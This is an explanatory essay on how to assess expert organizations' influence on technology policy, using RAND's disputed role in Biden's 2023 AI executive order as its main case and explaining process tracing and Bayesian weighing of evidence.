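# Measuring how much expert organizations shape technology policy

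## What it means for an expert organization to influence a decision

An expert organization is one that mainly produces research or advice for policymakers, such as a think tank, university policy centre or expert commission. These organizations publish reports, testify to legislatures, brief officials and sometimes lend staff to government. Journalists, politicians and the organizations themselves often credit or blame them for particular decisions. Political scientists and professional evaluators have worked for decades on how to check such claims, and some doubt that it can be done.

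Accounts differ on how much the American think tank RAND shaped the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, that RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress some weeks before the signing. A RAND spokesperson had earlier said that RAND supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts.

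The other claim comes from On Think Tanks, an organization that studies and advises think tanks. An undated essay on its site argues that a think tank is probably not responsible for the influence credited to it. The policy might have come anyway, other organizations were usually recommending the same thing, and an official who cites a study may have decided before reading it. The essay repeats a comparison by John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who likened claims of policy influence to several men claiming to be a baby's father, with no DNA test to settle the matter.

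### Influence as a difference

These positions differ partly because they use the word "influence" differently. Here it means the difference an actor made to a decision, compared with what would have happened without that actor. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, use a similar definition. They treat influence as control over political outcomes, and count actors as powerful if they move outcomes closer to what they want. They prefer this to measuring an actor's resources or its hold over other people, because researchers can observe effects on policy. The definition used here doesn't require the actor to want the result, so a think tank also has influence if its report provokes officials into doing the opposite of what it recommends.

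Influence comes in degrees. Suppose officials were 70 percent likely to adopt a testing requirement, and a think tank's briefing raised the likelihood to 80 percent. The think tank had some influence, even though officials would probably have adopted the requirement without it. A briefing can also affect what the requirement contains or how soon officials adopt it. Influence is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the briefing.

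People often measure something easier to observe instead of influence, and activity is the easiest to observe. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a draft AI bill from the company Anthropic leaked in October 2026 and set off a backlash. The draft is good evidence of the company's effort, but not of what Congress will pass.

Access is a step closer to the decision, but it does not guarantee influence. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, described a trip to Austin by a dozen congressional aides, who met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Those companies got a hearing that most people do not get, but the trip alone does not show whether any aide changed the bill afterwards. In Peru, schools stayed closed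 for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the education ministers for most of that time had previously directed two of the country's leading think tanks. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) lists the case among the failures of expert influence, because education experts never made a convincing case for reopening.

Agreement between an organization's advice and a government's policy is often weaker evidence of influence than it looks. At a hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, a member of Congress welcomed that the administration's plan shared many tenets with the report of a congressional AI task force. One was continuing the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. The programme already existed, so the administration could have had the idea of continuing it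 without the task force.

Influence is easily confused with success, meaning that an actor got what it wanted. Dür and De Bièvre point out that judging influence by success makes a group look more influential than it is when the public already shares its position. It can also make a group look less influential than it is, because a group that holds off strong opponents may prevent a worse policy and still dislike the policy that results.

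### Who is trying to influence whom

Expert organizations work on technology policy alongside companies, trade associations and funders, and the differences among them affect how to interpret the evidence. In the United States, most think tanks and private universities are charities, and tax law limits how much charities may lobby. Companies and trade associations may lobby without limit, though federal law requires them to report it.

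RAND is a nonprofit funded by contracts and grants. It had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, and in 2023 it received $16 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy for work that included risks from advanced AI. In testimony to the House science committee, Matheny described RAND's safeguards, which include conflict-of-interest screening and disclosure of who paid for published research. Such an organization depends on a reputation for being right and independent, but it also has to persuade funders that its work matters. On Think Tanks argues that this is why so many think tanks overstate their influence. The incentive can reverse when a decision becomes controversial. By Cruz's account, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it, and the spokesperson's more modest version came later.

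University centres are protected by a larger institution, but they sometimes have only one important donor. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the funding for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The headline claims influence, but the article concedes that staff ties do not mean the centre or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

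Expert commissions are different again, because government creates them to hear from them. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology met the president to discuss AI before it issued a report on the subject. Such a body is meant to have access, so its access is very little evidence of influence.

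Companies have a direct commercial stake and, unlike think tanks, can threaten to move investment and jobs elsewhere. Dür and De Bièvre note that this threat can sway governments without any lobbying. A trade association speaks for many companies at once, so its public position may be a compromise that none of its members would have chosen alone. Funders mostly act through others, but sometimes those others work inside government. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) draws on Politico's reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

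### Four kinds of decision

Anyone who claims that an expert organization influenced policy has to identify a decision and explain why the person who signed it made that choice.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that means for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it | Many people had to agree, and there is a public record of votes and amendments |
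| Executive order | The president signs it, on existing legal authority | One person can change course in a day |
| Agency rule | A senior official of the agency signs it | The agency usually explains itself in writing and often takes public comments |
| Licence decision | The agency answers one applicant | The public seldom sees the application or the reasons |

The Daily Herald credited an informal group of technology insiders with helping to draft and promote the statute that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The statute also needed majorities in both chambers of Congress to pass. President Biden's AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), rested on his own authority and needed no vote. Rules and licences matter most for computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes US export controls, which require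 a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, and decides the licence applications.

### Agenda, content and blocking

An actor can affect whether officials take up a subject, change what they decide about it, or stop them from acting. A 2026 AI order involved all three within a few weeks.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the White House was considering the order after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The draft invited companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Think tanks that had urged testing for years might claim that they put it on the agenda, but Mythos is the obvious rival explanation.

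On 21 May President Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, while executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because officials had settled on a text, the ceremony was hours away, and the president changed his mind after the calls. It is much weaker evidence about any one caller. If Musk's call would have been enough without Zuckerberg's, and Zuckerberg's without Musk's, then removing either call would not have changed the outcome, though removing the whole campaign might have. It therefore makes more sense to attribute the influence to the campaign than to any one caller.

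On 2 June Trump signed an order after all. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that it asked companies for up to 30 days. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called the new version "gutted" and blamed the lobbying. The timing and direction of the change fit that explanation. But the agencies had also been fighting over who should run the tests, Trump's advisers disagreed in public about licensing, and more than 60 of his supporters had signed a letter asking for mandatory testing. The callers clearly delayed the order, though it is harder to say how much of the cut from 90 days to 30 they caused.

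### Why credit is hard to assign

The 2026 order is an easy case because it took weeks and the press followed it closely. Most cases take longer, have several causes pushing the same way, and get less attention. *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence* (Siar, 2023) cites an estimate that research takes 17 years on average to reach policy and practice. The figure comes from medicine and may not apply to AI policy, but even a delay of three or four years is long enough for officials to leave and memories to fade.

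Secrecy is another obstacle. The public knows about the calls to Trump because people talked to reporters, and the dispute over RAND's part in the Biden order is largely about drafts that outsiders have not seen. Officials also choose their advisers. On Think Tanks notes that Democrats in Congress tend to invite witnesses from liberal think tanks and Republicans from conservative ones. Testimony that matches the eventual law may therefore show only that lawmakers invited witnesses who already agreed with them.

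Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials use social research, argued in 1977 that they use it "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted by Carrie Conaway). She called this the enlightenment function of research. Over years, ideas from many studies shape how officials see a subject, including which options seem reasonable, and can make problems seem more or less urgent. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the field for relying too heavily on the common picture of research use as a straight line, in which an official has a question, finds a study and acts on it.

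*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven ways of thinking about research use. One is tactical use, in which officials cite research to delay a decision or shift the blame for an unpopular one. Another is enlightenment, in which ideas from research gradually shape how officials think. Counting citations can miss enlightenment, because officials may no longer know where an idea came from. It can also overstate influence by including tactical citations, since the cited research may not have affected the decision.

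### Whether attribution is possible at all

Funders hire evaluators to find out whether grants achieved anything. Many evaluators have given up on attribution, the claim that an organization caused a policy, and settled for contribution, the claim that it was one of the things that helped. The undated On Think Tanks essay rejects this compromise. It argues, rightly, it seems, that contribution is only partial attribution and so still requires a counterfactual, a comparison with a world in which the organization did nothing.

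The essay's other main argument is weaker. It traces a think tank's abilities back to the universities that trained its staff and the donors who paid for them, and concludes that the influence was never the think tank's own. By that standard nothing would count as a cause, since every cause has earlier causes. An organization can make a difference without being the ultimate source of its own talents. It can also influence a decision for which the official who signs remains fully responsible, because responsibility and influence are different things. The essay also allows that a think tank might fairly claim to have sped up a change, which is a claim about what would otherwise have happened.

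*Say it with confidence* (2025), also published by On Think Tanks, makes the case for attribution. Its author had worked on policy influence for two decades and had long told clients that "attribution is a mirage", but then interviewed dozens of ministers, researchers and civil society leaders about the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body at the World Health Organization. They named policies and careers that they believed would not have happened without the Alliance. The author now thinks that when a varied and well-informed group of insiders says this with confidence, it should count as evidence of impact.

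Insiders' testimony should count, but how much depends on who is speaking. Insiders know about meetings that left no record, but they may also owe the organization grants or contacts, which gives them reason to be generous about its influence. The author acknowledges that the interviews were not an evaluation and had nothing like a control group. An organization's own impact report deserves more caution, since it usually rests on friendly witnesses of this kind.

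Political scientists tend to take positions between those of the two essays. Siar accepts that experiments rarely suit the subject and that crediting a policy to a single study is usually a mistake, but considers assessment "doable". Dür and De Bièvre recommend asking explicitly what would have happened without a given group's lobbying. They acknowledge that the investigator then has to spell out how the decision was made, and that the findings apply less to other decisions. One of their contributors, Cornelia Woll, concluded after three case studies of trade negotiations that it is sometimes better not to study influence directly.

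The sceptics have a strong case against claims of slow, diffuse influence and against any organization that claims sole credit. Their case is weaker for a single dated decision with drafts, meetings and known opponents, and Cruz's claim is partly about such a decision. Anyone can compare RAND's six recommendations with the text of the order, and could see which sentences survived if RAND's drafts became public. It is harder to establish whether the White House would have written something similar without RAND, but officials who worked on the order could say what they had planned before the drafts arrived. No comparable record exists for the broader claim that RAND changed how Washington thinks about AI.

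## Turning a claim of influence into one that can be checked

The claim that RAND played a key role in writing President Biden's AI order is too vague to test. The order covers subjects as different as visas for AI researchers and labels for AI-made images, and a "key role" could mean that RAND supplied one number or that it decided what the White House would demand of companies. Almost any finding would fit, so an investigator has to narrow the claim until evidence could show it to be wrong.

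### Stating the claim

The first step is to specify whose influence is being claimed. Cruz's letter for the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's December 2023 report that RAND's drafts came from a senior information scientist and other staff. The scientist was apparently Jeff Alstott, who held that title when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) noted that the opinions were his own, not RAND's. "RAND" might therefore mean the institution, Matheny or a handful of employees, and an investigator who doesn't choose will end up counting whatever anyone there did.

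To check a claim of influence over Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, an investigator needs a feature of the order small enough that somebody must have chosen it. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) contains a good one. It required the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on their training of powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security, including how they protected the models and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

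Officials may have settled on the reporting requirement months before the signing, and advice given after that point cannot have caused it. The claim also needs to specify what would have happened without RAND. The order might have had no reporting requirement, a voluntary one, or the same one with a different threshold. Changing only the threshold would be a much smaller achievement than creating the requirement.

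A checkable version of the claim might be that, without advice and drafts from Alstott and his colleagues, the order would not have required companies to report large training runs. A White House outline that already contained the requirement before RAND got involved would be strong evidence against it.

The next step is to list rival explanations. Officials may have already wanted the requirement and asked RAND only for wording. Another organization may have proposed it. Or officials and RAND staff may have shared the idea because they had worked together. Both Matheny and Alstott had served on the National Security Council and in the White House science office.

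The investigator then writes down what evidence to expect under each explanation. If the idea was RAND's, it should appear in a RAND document before it appears in any White House draft. If officials only wanted wording from RAND, there should be an earlier internal outline and a request for drafting help. If the idea came from another organization, officials should have received that organization's proposal in time to use it. If former colleagues shared the idea, traces of it should survive in papers from their time in government. The investigator should do this before looking at the evidence, because people tend to fit whatever they find to the story they already believe. A modest statement from RAND can be read as honesty or as concealment. Process tracing adds formal tests of how strongly each finding favours one explanation.

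### Five kinds of evidence

Connection means shared funders or staff. It is easy to find in grant databases and biographies, and it helps an investigator decide where to look, but it cannot show that anybody discussed the decision. For example, RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy are a connection, but the grant records would be the same if RAND had never spoken to the White House about the order.

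Access is documented contact with officials about the decision itself, such as a briefing or an emailed draft. It shows that an organization had a chance to influence the decision, but not that officials listened. A lack of recorded contact proves little unless the records are complete.

Use means that officials drew on the work, for example by copying a passage or asking the researcher for figures. The work was then part of the policy process, though the use may be only tactical, in Weiss's sense.

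A match means that the decision adopted a specific proposal that few others were making. "Invest in AI safety" does not qualify because so many people recommended it. An unusual number or legal device is much stronger evidence of influence. Even then, officials and the organization may have taken the idea from the same source, or officials may have suggested it to the organization.

Difference is evidence that the outcome would have been otherwise without the organization, and it is the only one of the five that amounts to influence. The closest substitutes for observing it are an earlier draft without the feature, a similar decision the organization took no part in, and an official's account of the original plan.

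A claim of influence can be true without all of these kinds of evidence. A published paper can change the mind of an official who never met its author, which would be influence without access. If officials react against a report, it makes a difference to policy even though the policy doesn't match its recommendations.

### Three methods and their errors

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, divides the methods for measuring influence into process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. The paper is about lobbying, but the same division works for expert organizations, with their published recommendations taking the place of a lobby's demands.

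Process tracing means testing a causal account of one decision against the evidence each step should have left. The researcher follows a group's aims, its contacts with officials, the officials' response and the group's satisfaction with the result. Someone who studies only a few decisions can learn enough about each to weigh rival explanations. But if the lobbying happened behind closed doors, a strict researcher may conclude that there was no influence, so Dür expects the method to underestimate it. Interviews can fill gaps, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials have reason to deny it. Researchers also lack a standard for judging how much influence a group had. Dür describes an oil-shipping group that vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and helped to prevent it. The researcher who studied the case still judged the group not particularly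 influential, because it had influenced only technical questions.

Attributed influence is influence as judged by the actor itself, its peers or insiders, usually in a survey. It is relatively simple to collect, and respondents can take account of channels that leave no written record. But it measures perception. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. Outside experts may repeat accepted beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

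Preference attainment measures how close an outcome is to what an actor asked for. Researchers can apply it to many decisions, and it can detect influence even when all the lobbying was secret. Dür expects it to overestimate influence, since success can have other causes. The method also doesn't show how a group got its way, and researchers may mistake a bargaining position for what a group really wanted. Simple counts of successes can instead underestimate influence, because a group that succeeds on 20 percent of issues may have won every one it cared about.

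| Method | Decisions it suits | Records it needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | One dated decision, such as an executive order | Drafts, emails, calendars, interviews | Mistakes missing records for missing influence |
| Attributed influence | An organization's standing across a field or over years | Surveys and interviews with insiders | Measures reputation |
| Preference attainment | Many statutes or rules, or one with many separate provisions | Testimony, public comments, final texts | Credits a group for what would have happened anyway |

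Licence decisions suit none of these methods well, because so little of the record is public.

Dür recommends combining methods, partly because process tracing and preference attainment err in opposite directions and may correct each other. These errors may not cancel out, so for a single decision it is probably safer to treat the two results as a low and a high estimate. He admits that combining methods takes more work, which leaves time for fewer cases. He also asks what to do when two methods disagree but offers no rule.

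### RAND and the order of October 2023

Contact is the best-supported part of the claim. RAND itself conceded that it gave advice, which is strong evidence of access because an organization has little reason to admit to a controversial role it never had.

The extent of RAND's work is much less certain, and claims about it grew as they were repeated. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which appeared within a day or so of Politico's report, stated that RAND's work included drafting the final documents. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported only "substantial" drafts. Dated drafts and emails would show how much RAND wrote. Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry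 Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). An investigator could use the names and dates to decide whom to interview, but not to establish who proposed what.

The six recommendations that Cruz saw reflected in the order were ones Alstott had made to the Senate subcommittee. The table compares them with Section 4 of the order, the part in which RAND was reportedly most involved.

| What Alstott recommended | What Section 4 did |
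|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report location and capacity; Commerce proposes rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers above that threshold report what protection they use |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report their own test results |
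| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must verify their customers | The White House science office writes a framework encouraging customer screening |
| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it |

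Cruz was roughly right about the subjects but not the content. One recommendation has no real counterpart in Section 4, and the order weakened the other five, mostly by replacing a duty to do something with a duty to report it or with encouragement. A president cannot create a licensing system for AI models by executive order alone, so the White House may have taken as much of the advice as the law allowed. The weaker measures therefore don't show that RAND failed to persuade anyone.

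The most discussed provision, the reporting requirement for training runs, appears in Matheny's testimony from earlier in the year but is not among Alstott's six. On 19 April, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, urged the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to a House committee without naming the Act, and put the threshold at 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Act and used 10^26.

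The two thresholds are closer than they look, because the April figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations if an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations. The 10^26 figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Alstott described it as several times more than any existing system had used, so anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models and spare the current one might have picked the same number. Combining the Defense Production Act with reporting on clusters and training runs is more distinctive, and Matheny proposed it in public six months before the signing. His proposal is better evidence of a match than Alstott's testimony, which came only six weeks before the signing, when RAND staff may already have known what the draft contained.

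Other numbers in the order do not come from this testimony. Matheny suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and Alstott put the figure at 10,000. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. It also set a lower training threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a threshold none of the three testimonies mentioned. An investigator with the drafts should look for the origin of the 10^23 figure, because it is a less obvious choice than 10^26 and its origin would be better evidence of who was shaping the text.

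Others may also have proposed these provisions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), another Washington think tank, advised the White House science office on advanced AI in July 2023. Its advice covered incident response and information sharing, so RAND was not alone on the general subject. That same month, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. Officials could have moved from those promises to compulsory reporting by themselves. Judging how distinctive Matheny's proposal was would require searching the public comments and congressional testimony from that spring and summer for other reporting thresholds.

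The White House also had people with similar backgrounds. Personnel records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while working at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to help craft AI policy. Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. If RAND had not been involved in 2023, the administration could still have drawn on much the same ideas. If hiring Buchanan mattered, Matheny exercised that influence as an official, before he ran RAND.

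A RAND spokesperson's talk of initial recommendations is stronger evidence of influence than Cruz allowed when he treated it as an attempt to minimize RAND's part. An unnamed AI researcher, whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico's report, objected that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. That distinction matters because a think tank that first suggests a requirement in a short memo may change policy more than one that writes many pages to an official's specification. RAND's statement therefore supports the claim that it influenced some provisions, though it doesn't identify them or establish that officials would otherwise have left them out. A spokesperson has also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which doesn't rule out work by his staff.

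Much of the coverage focused on connections instead. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated Politico's point that Open Philanthropy had funded RAND. In October, Politico had also described a fellowship network with the same funder. The funding may help explain why RAND had staff working on the subject, but it doesn't help establish who wrote Section 4.2.

The evidence that RAND had access is strong, and the order's reporting requirement is a good match for what RAND recommended. The evidence that officials used its advice is moderate, since RAND concedes that it made recommendations but the public cannot see what officials did with them. Whether RAND made a difference remains unproven. The most useful record would be a White House outline of the order from before RAND's first contact. Presidential records open to public requests only five years after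 a president leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030, and some confidential advice can stay closed for up to twelve years. Commerce and other agencies may hold copies that people can request now, although agencies can withhold internal deliberations. It would be quicker to ask RAND for its drafts and former officials for what they remember.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The revocation doesn't affect who shaped the text, but anyone who credits RAND with a lasting effect on policy has to name something that survived. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, RAND researchers warned that a new president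 could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

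## Process tracing: testing a causal account against rival explanations

An investigator can use process tracing to work out which of the closed records on RAND and Biden's AI order matter most and how much each would prove, much as a detective tests a theory of a crime. According to *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2015), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George took the term from cognitive psychology in 1979.

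### Breaking the account into steps

Suppose an agency issues a rule requiring AI companies to report serious security breaches within 72 hours. A think tank's report had recommended exactly that, and its director says the report is the reason for the requirement. The main rival explanation is that agency staff were already planning it.

The investigator first divides the director's account into three steps: the officials drafting the rule received the report, one of them took the idea from it and proposed the requirement to colleagues, and the agency's leaders approved it. The first step should have left an email or a calendar entry, the second a memo or a comment on a draft, and the third a later draft that contains the requirement. The dates of these documents matter as much as their contents, because a draft that contained the requirement before the report arrived would refute the account.

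If staff planned the requirement themselves, there should be an early outline that mentions it, or a question to the agency's lawyers about whether the agency could demand such reports. The investigator has to look for these papers as hard as for the others. Bennett and Checkel warn against giving a favourite explanation "first mover advantage", which means tracing it in detail and turning to its rivals only to explain facts that don't fit it. They also consider the explanations given by participants and journalists worth testing as rivals. The rivals need not all get equal time, since one dated document may be enough to rule out a weak one.

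The starting date can bias the result too. Bennett and Checkel suggest beginning at a moment when the decision could still have gone several ways, or when an important person became involved. For the breach rule, that is probably the day the agency decided to write a rule. An investigator who began with the publication of the report would miss any earlier plans.

Sometimes an investigator thinks of an explanation only after reading the files. The investigator can't then test it with the documents that suggested it, but can test it with other documents from the same case.

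### The four tests

Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts evidence by two properties. Evidence is certain when it must exist if the explanation is true, and unique when it is unlikely to exist if the explanation is false. Combining these properties gives four tests.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence is neither certain to appear if an account is true nor unique to that account. For example, the think tank's director might have met the agency head twice while officials were writing the rule. Such people meet for many reasons, and a report can influence officials without any meeting, so the finding barely changes the odds that the report shaped the rule. Several independent pieces of such evidence that support the same account change the odds more.

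A hoop test uses evidence that is certain but not unique, so a claim must pass it to stay in contention. For the claim to hold in the breach case, the drafters must have known of the think tank's proposal before the requirement first appeared in a draft. Failing this test nearly eliminates the claim, but passing adds little support, because every organization that had written to the agency by then would pass too. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the crime. The more people were in the state that day, the less the suspect's presence supports guilt.

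A smoking gun is unique but not certain. It might be a memo in which the drafter proposes the 72-hour requirement and gives the report as the reason. Officials seldom write such things down, so not finding such a memo is weak evidence against the claim. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) describes a real example from Norway's 2019 reform of social benefits, where two researchers found a letter explaining that policymakers had changed course because of the threat of court action.

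Doubly decisive evidence is both certain and unique, like a bank camera that records the robbers' faces. The nearest equivalent for a rule would be the complete drafting file, with every version dated and every comment signed, which outsiders almost never see. If officials had rejected any deadline until one of them read the report, the file would confirm the director's account and eliminate the rival. If the requirement was already in the staff's first outline, the file would do the reverse.

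Evidence seldom fits one of the four types of test exactly. Barrenechea and Mahoney (2019), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, treat the tests as zones in a continuous space. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the labels, because evidence always supports a claim to some degree and a pass-or-fail test hides how much.

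### The arithmetic

Fairfield and Charman measure that degree with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that its rival is true. Prior odds are the odds before the investigator looks at a piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) uses the same logic in a larger framework that combines evidence from inside a case with statistical patterns across many cases.

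Suppose the investigator of the breach rule starts by giving the director's account a probability of 0.25, so the prior odds are 0.25/0.75, or one to three. The hoop test comes first, and it checks whether the records show that the drafters had the report in time. If the account is true, that finding has a probability of 0.95 rather than 1, because emails go missing and officials pick up ideas in conversation. If the rival is true, the finding still has a probability of 0.60, because the think tank sends its reports to everyone.

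The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, about 1.58, which raises the odds to 0.53 and the probability to 0.35. The investigator then finds the memo. Its probability was 0.30 if the account is true. If the rival is true, it was 0.03 rather than zero, because an official who already wanted the requirement might still cite a report to support it. This likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 5.3 and the probability to 0.84.

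| Finding | Probability if the report caused the requirement | Probability if staff planned it anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the director's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters had the report in time | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.35 |
| No sign that they had it in time | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | Falls from 0.25 to 0.04 |
| Memo found, after the hoop test is passed | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | Rises from 0.35 to 0.84 |
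| Memo not found, after the hoop test is passed | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | Falls from 0.35 to 0.28 |

Failing the hoop test weakens a causal claim far more than passing it would strengthen the claim. The memo has the opposite effect, since finding it would strengthen the claim much more than not finding it would weaken it. An investigator with time for only one search should therefore consider how each possible result would affect the claim. If the aim is to eliminate weak claims with little effort, it makes sense to check the dates first.

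The starting figure of 0.25 is a judgement. Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation with different starting figures, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting figure. With a starting figure of 0.5, the same two findings would give 0.94.

A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so the same evidence can favor an explanation strongly over one rival and only weakly over another. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with Chile's decision in 2005 to end a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that the subsidy ended because the president had publicly linked it to inequality during an election campaign, which made it politically damaging for the right-wing opposition to defend. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had dropped the idea from several earlier reforms because the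 right resisted. Fairfield and Charman put the ratio for this evidence at about 1,000 to 1 against the rival explanation that Chile's party system encouraged consensus, because the same party system had produced no consensus before. They put it at only about 2 to 1 against the explanation that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

The breach memo has the same limitation. It helps separate the think tank's influence from the staff's own plans. If the think tank had copied the requirement from a trade association that was also lobbying the agency, the memo would not help separate their influence, because it could exist whichever of them had persuaded the agency.

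### Several accounts from one source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. Suppose the memo's author confirms in an interview that the report prompted the requirement. Counting the interview as another ratio of 10 would raise the probability from 0.84 to 0.98. But someone who has written such a memo will probably repeat its claim in an interview whichever explanation is true. Given the memo, the interview's ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability should stay near 0.84.

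In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the argument about inequality had compelled the opposition to act. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, since colleagues in government would have discussed the matter and come to a shared view. A newspaper article also adds little to an interview if the informant may have learned the story from it.

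Investigators often check interviews against documents and press reports. Bennett and Checkel point out that this check fails if all three come from the same few people with a reason to promote one version. Shared phrases or mistakes are a warning sign, as are accounts that all appear after one article. Cruz's letter, Liberty Nation and VentureBeat all relied on Politico for parts of the RAND story, so they count as one source for those parts.

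Even weak connections between pieces of evidence can change how strongly they support an explanation. López and colleagues imagine a researcher with twelve observations, nine supporting an explanation and three supporting its rival. Under their model, the evidence favours the explanation by about 21 to 1 if the observations are independent. With a correlation of 0.30 between every pair, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

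### Interviews, memoirs and released documents

When an official says that a report changed the agency's position, the researcher has observed only the statement. Fairfield and Charman recommend asking how probable the statement would be under each explanation. They imagine a presidential adviser who says that Congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's chief of staff had in fact bribed members of Congress, the adviser would have good reason to tell the same story, so the statement does little to show which explanation is right.

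By the same reasoning, a think tank director's claim of credit has a ratio close to 1, because directors claim credit for decisions they influenced and for many they didn't. An agency official who admits that outsiders supplied the key sentence is more believable, because the admission is slightly embarrassing. Bennett and Checkel's example is the billionaire Warren Buffett, who is more convincing than a person of moderate income when he argues that the rich should pay more tax.

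Interviews given years later are harder to judge because by then people know which decisions became famous. An official may sincerely remember a report as decisive after hearing others call it that for years. An account is suspect when it conflicts with a calendar or a dated draft, or when the speaker's role grows with each telling. It helps to ask for details that other records can confirm, such as who attended a meeting and which draft they discussed, before asking for an opinion about influence.

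Memoirs have the same weaknesses, and their authors write for the public. Bennett and Checkel distinguish public statements from private ones, and prepared remarks from spontaneous ones. A memo that someone expected to stay secret is usually better evidence than what they later published.

Documents can be biased too, because somebody decides which ones outsiders see. Bennett and Checkel note that a new government in control of the archives tends to release papers that embarrass its opponents. Leakers and congressional investigators also choose what to release. A researcher should find out who selected a set of papers and what they left out, since a genuine memo can mislead if the reply is missing.

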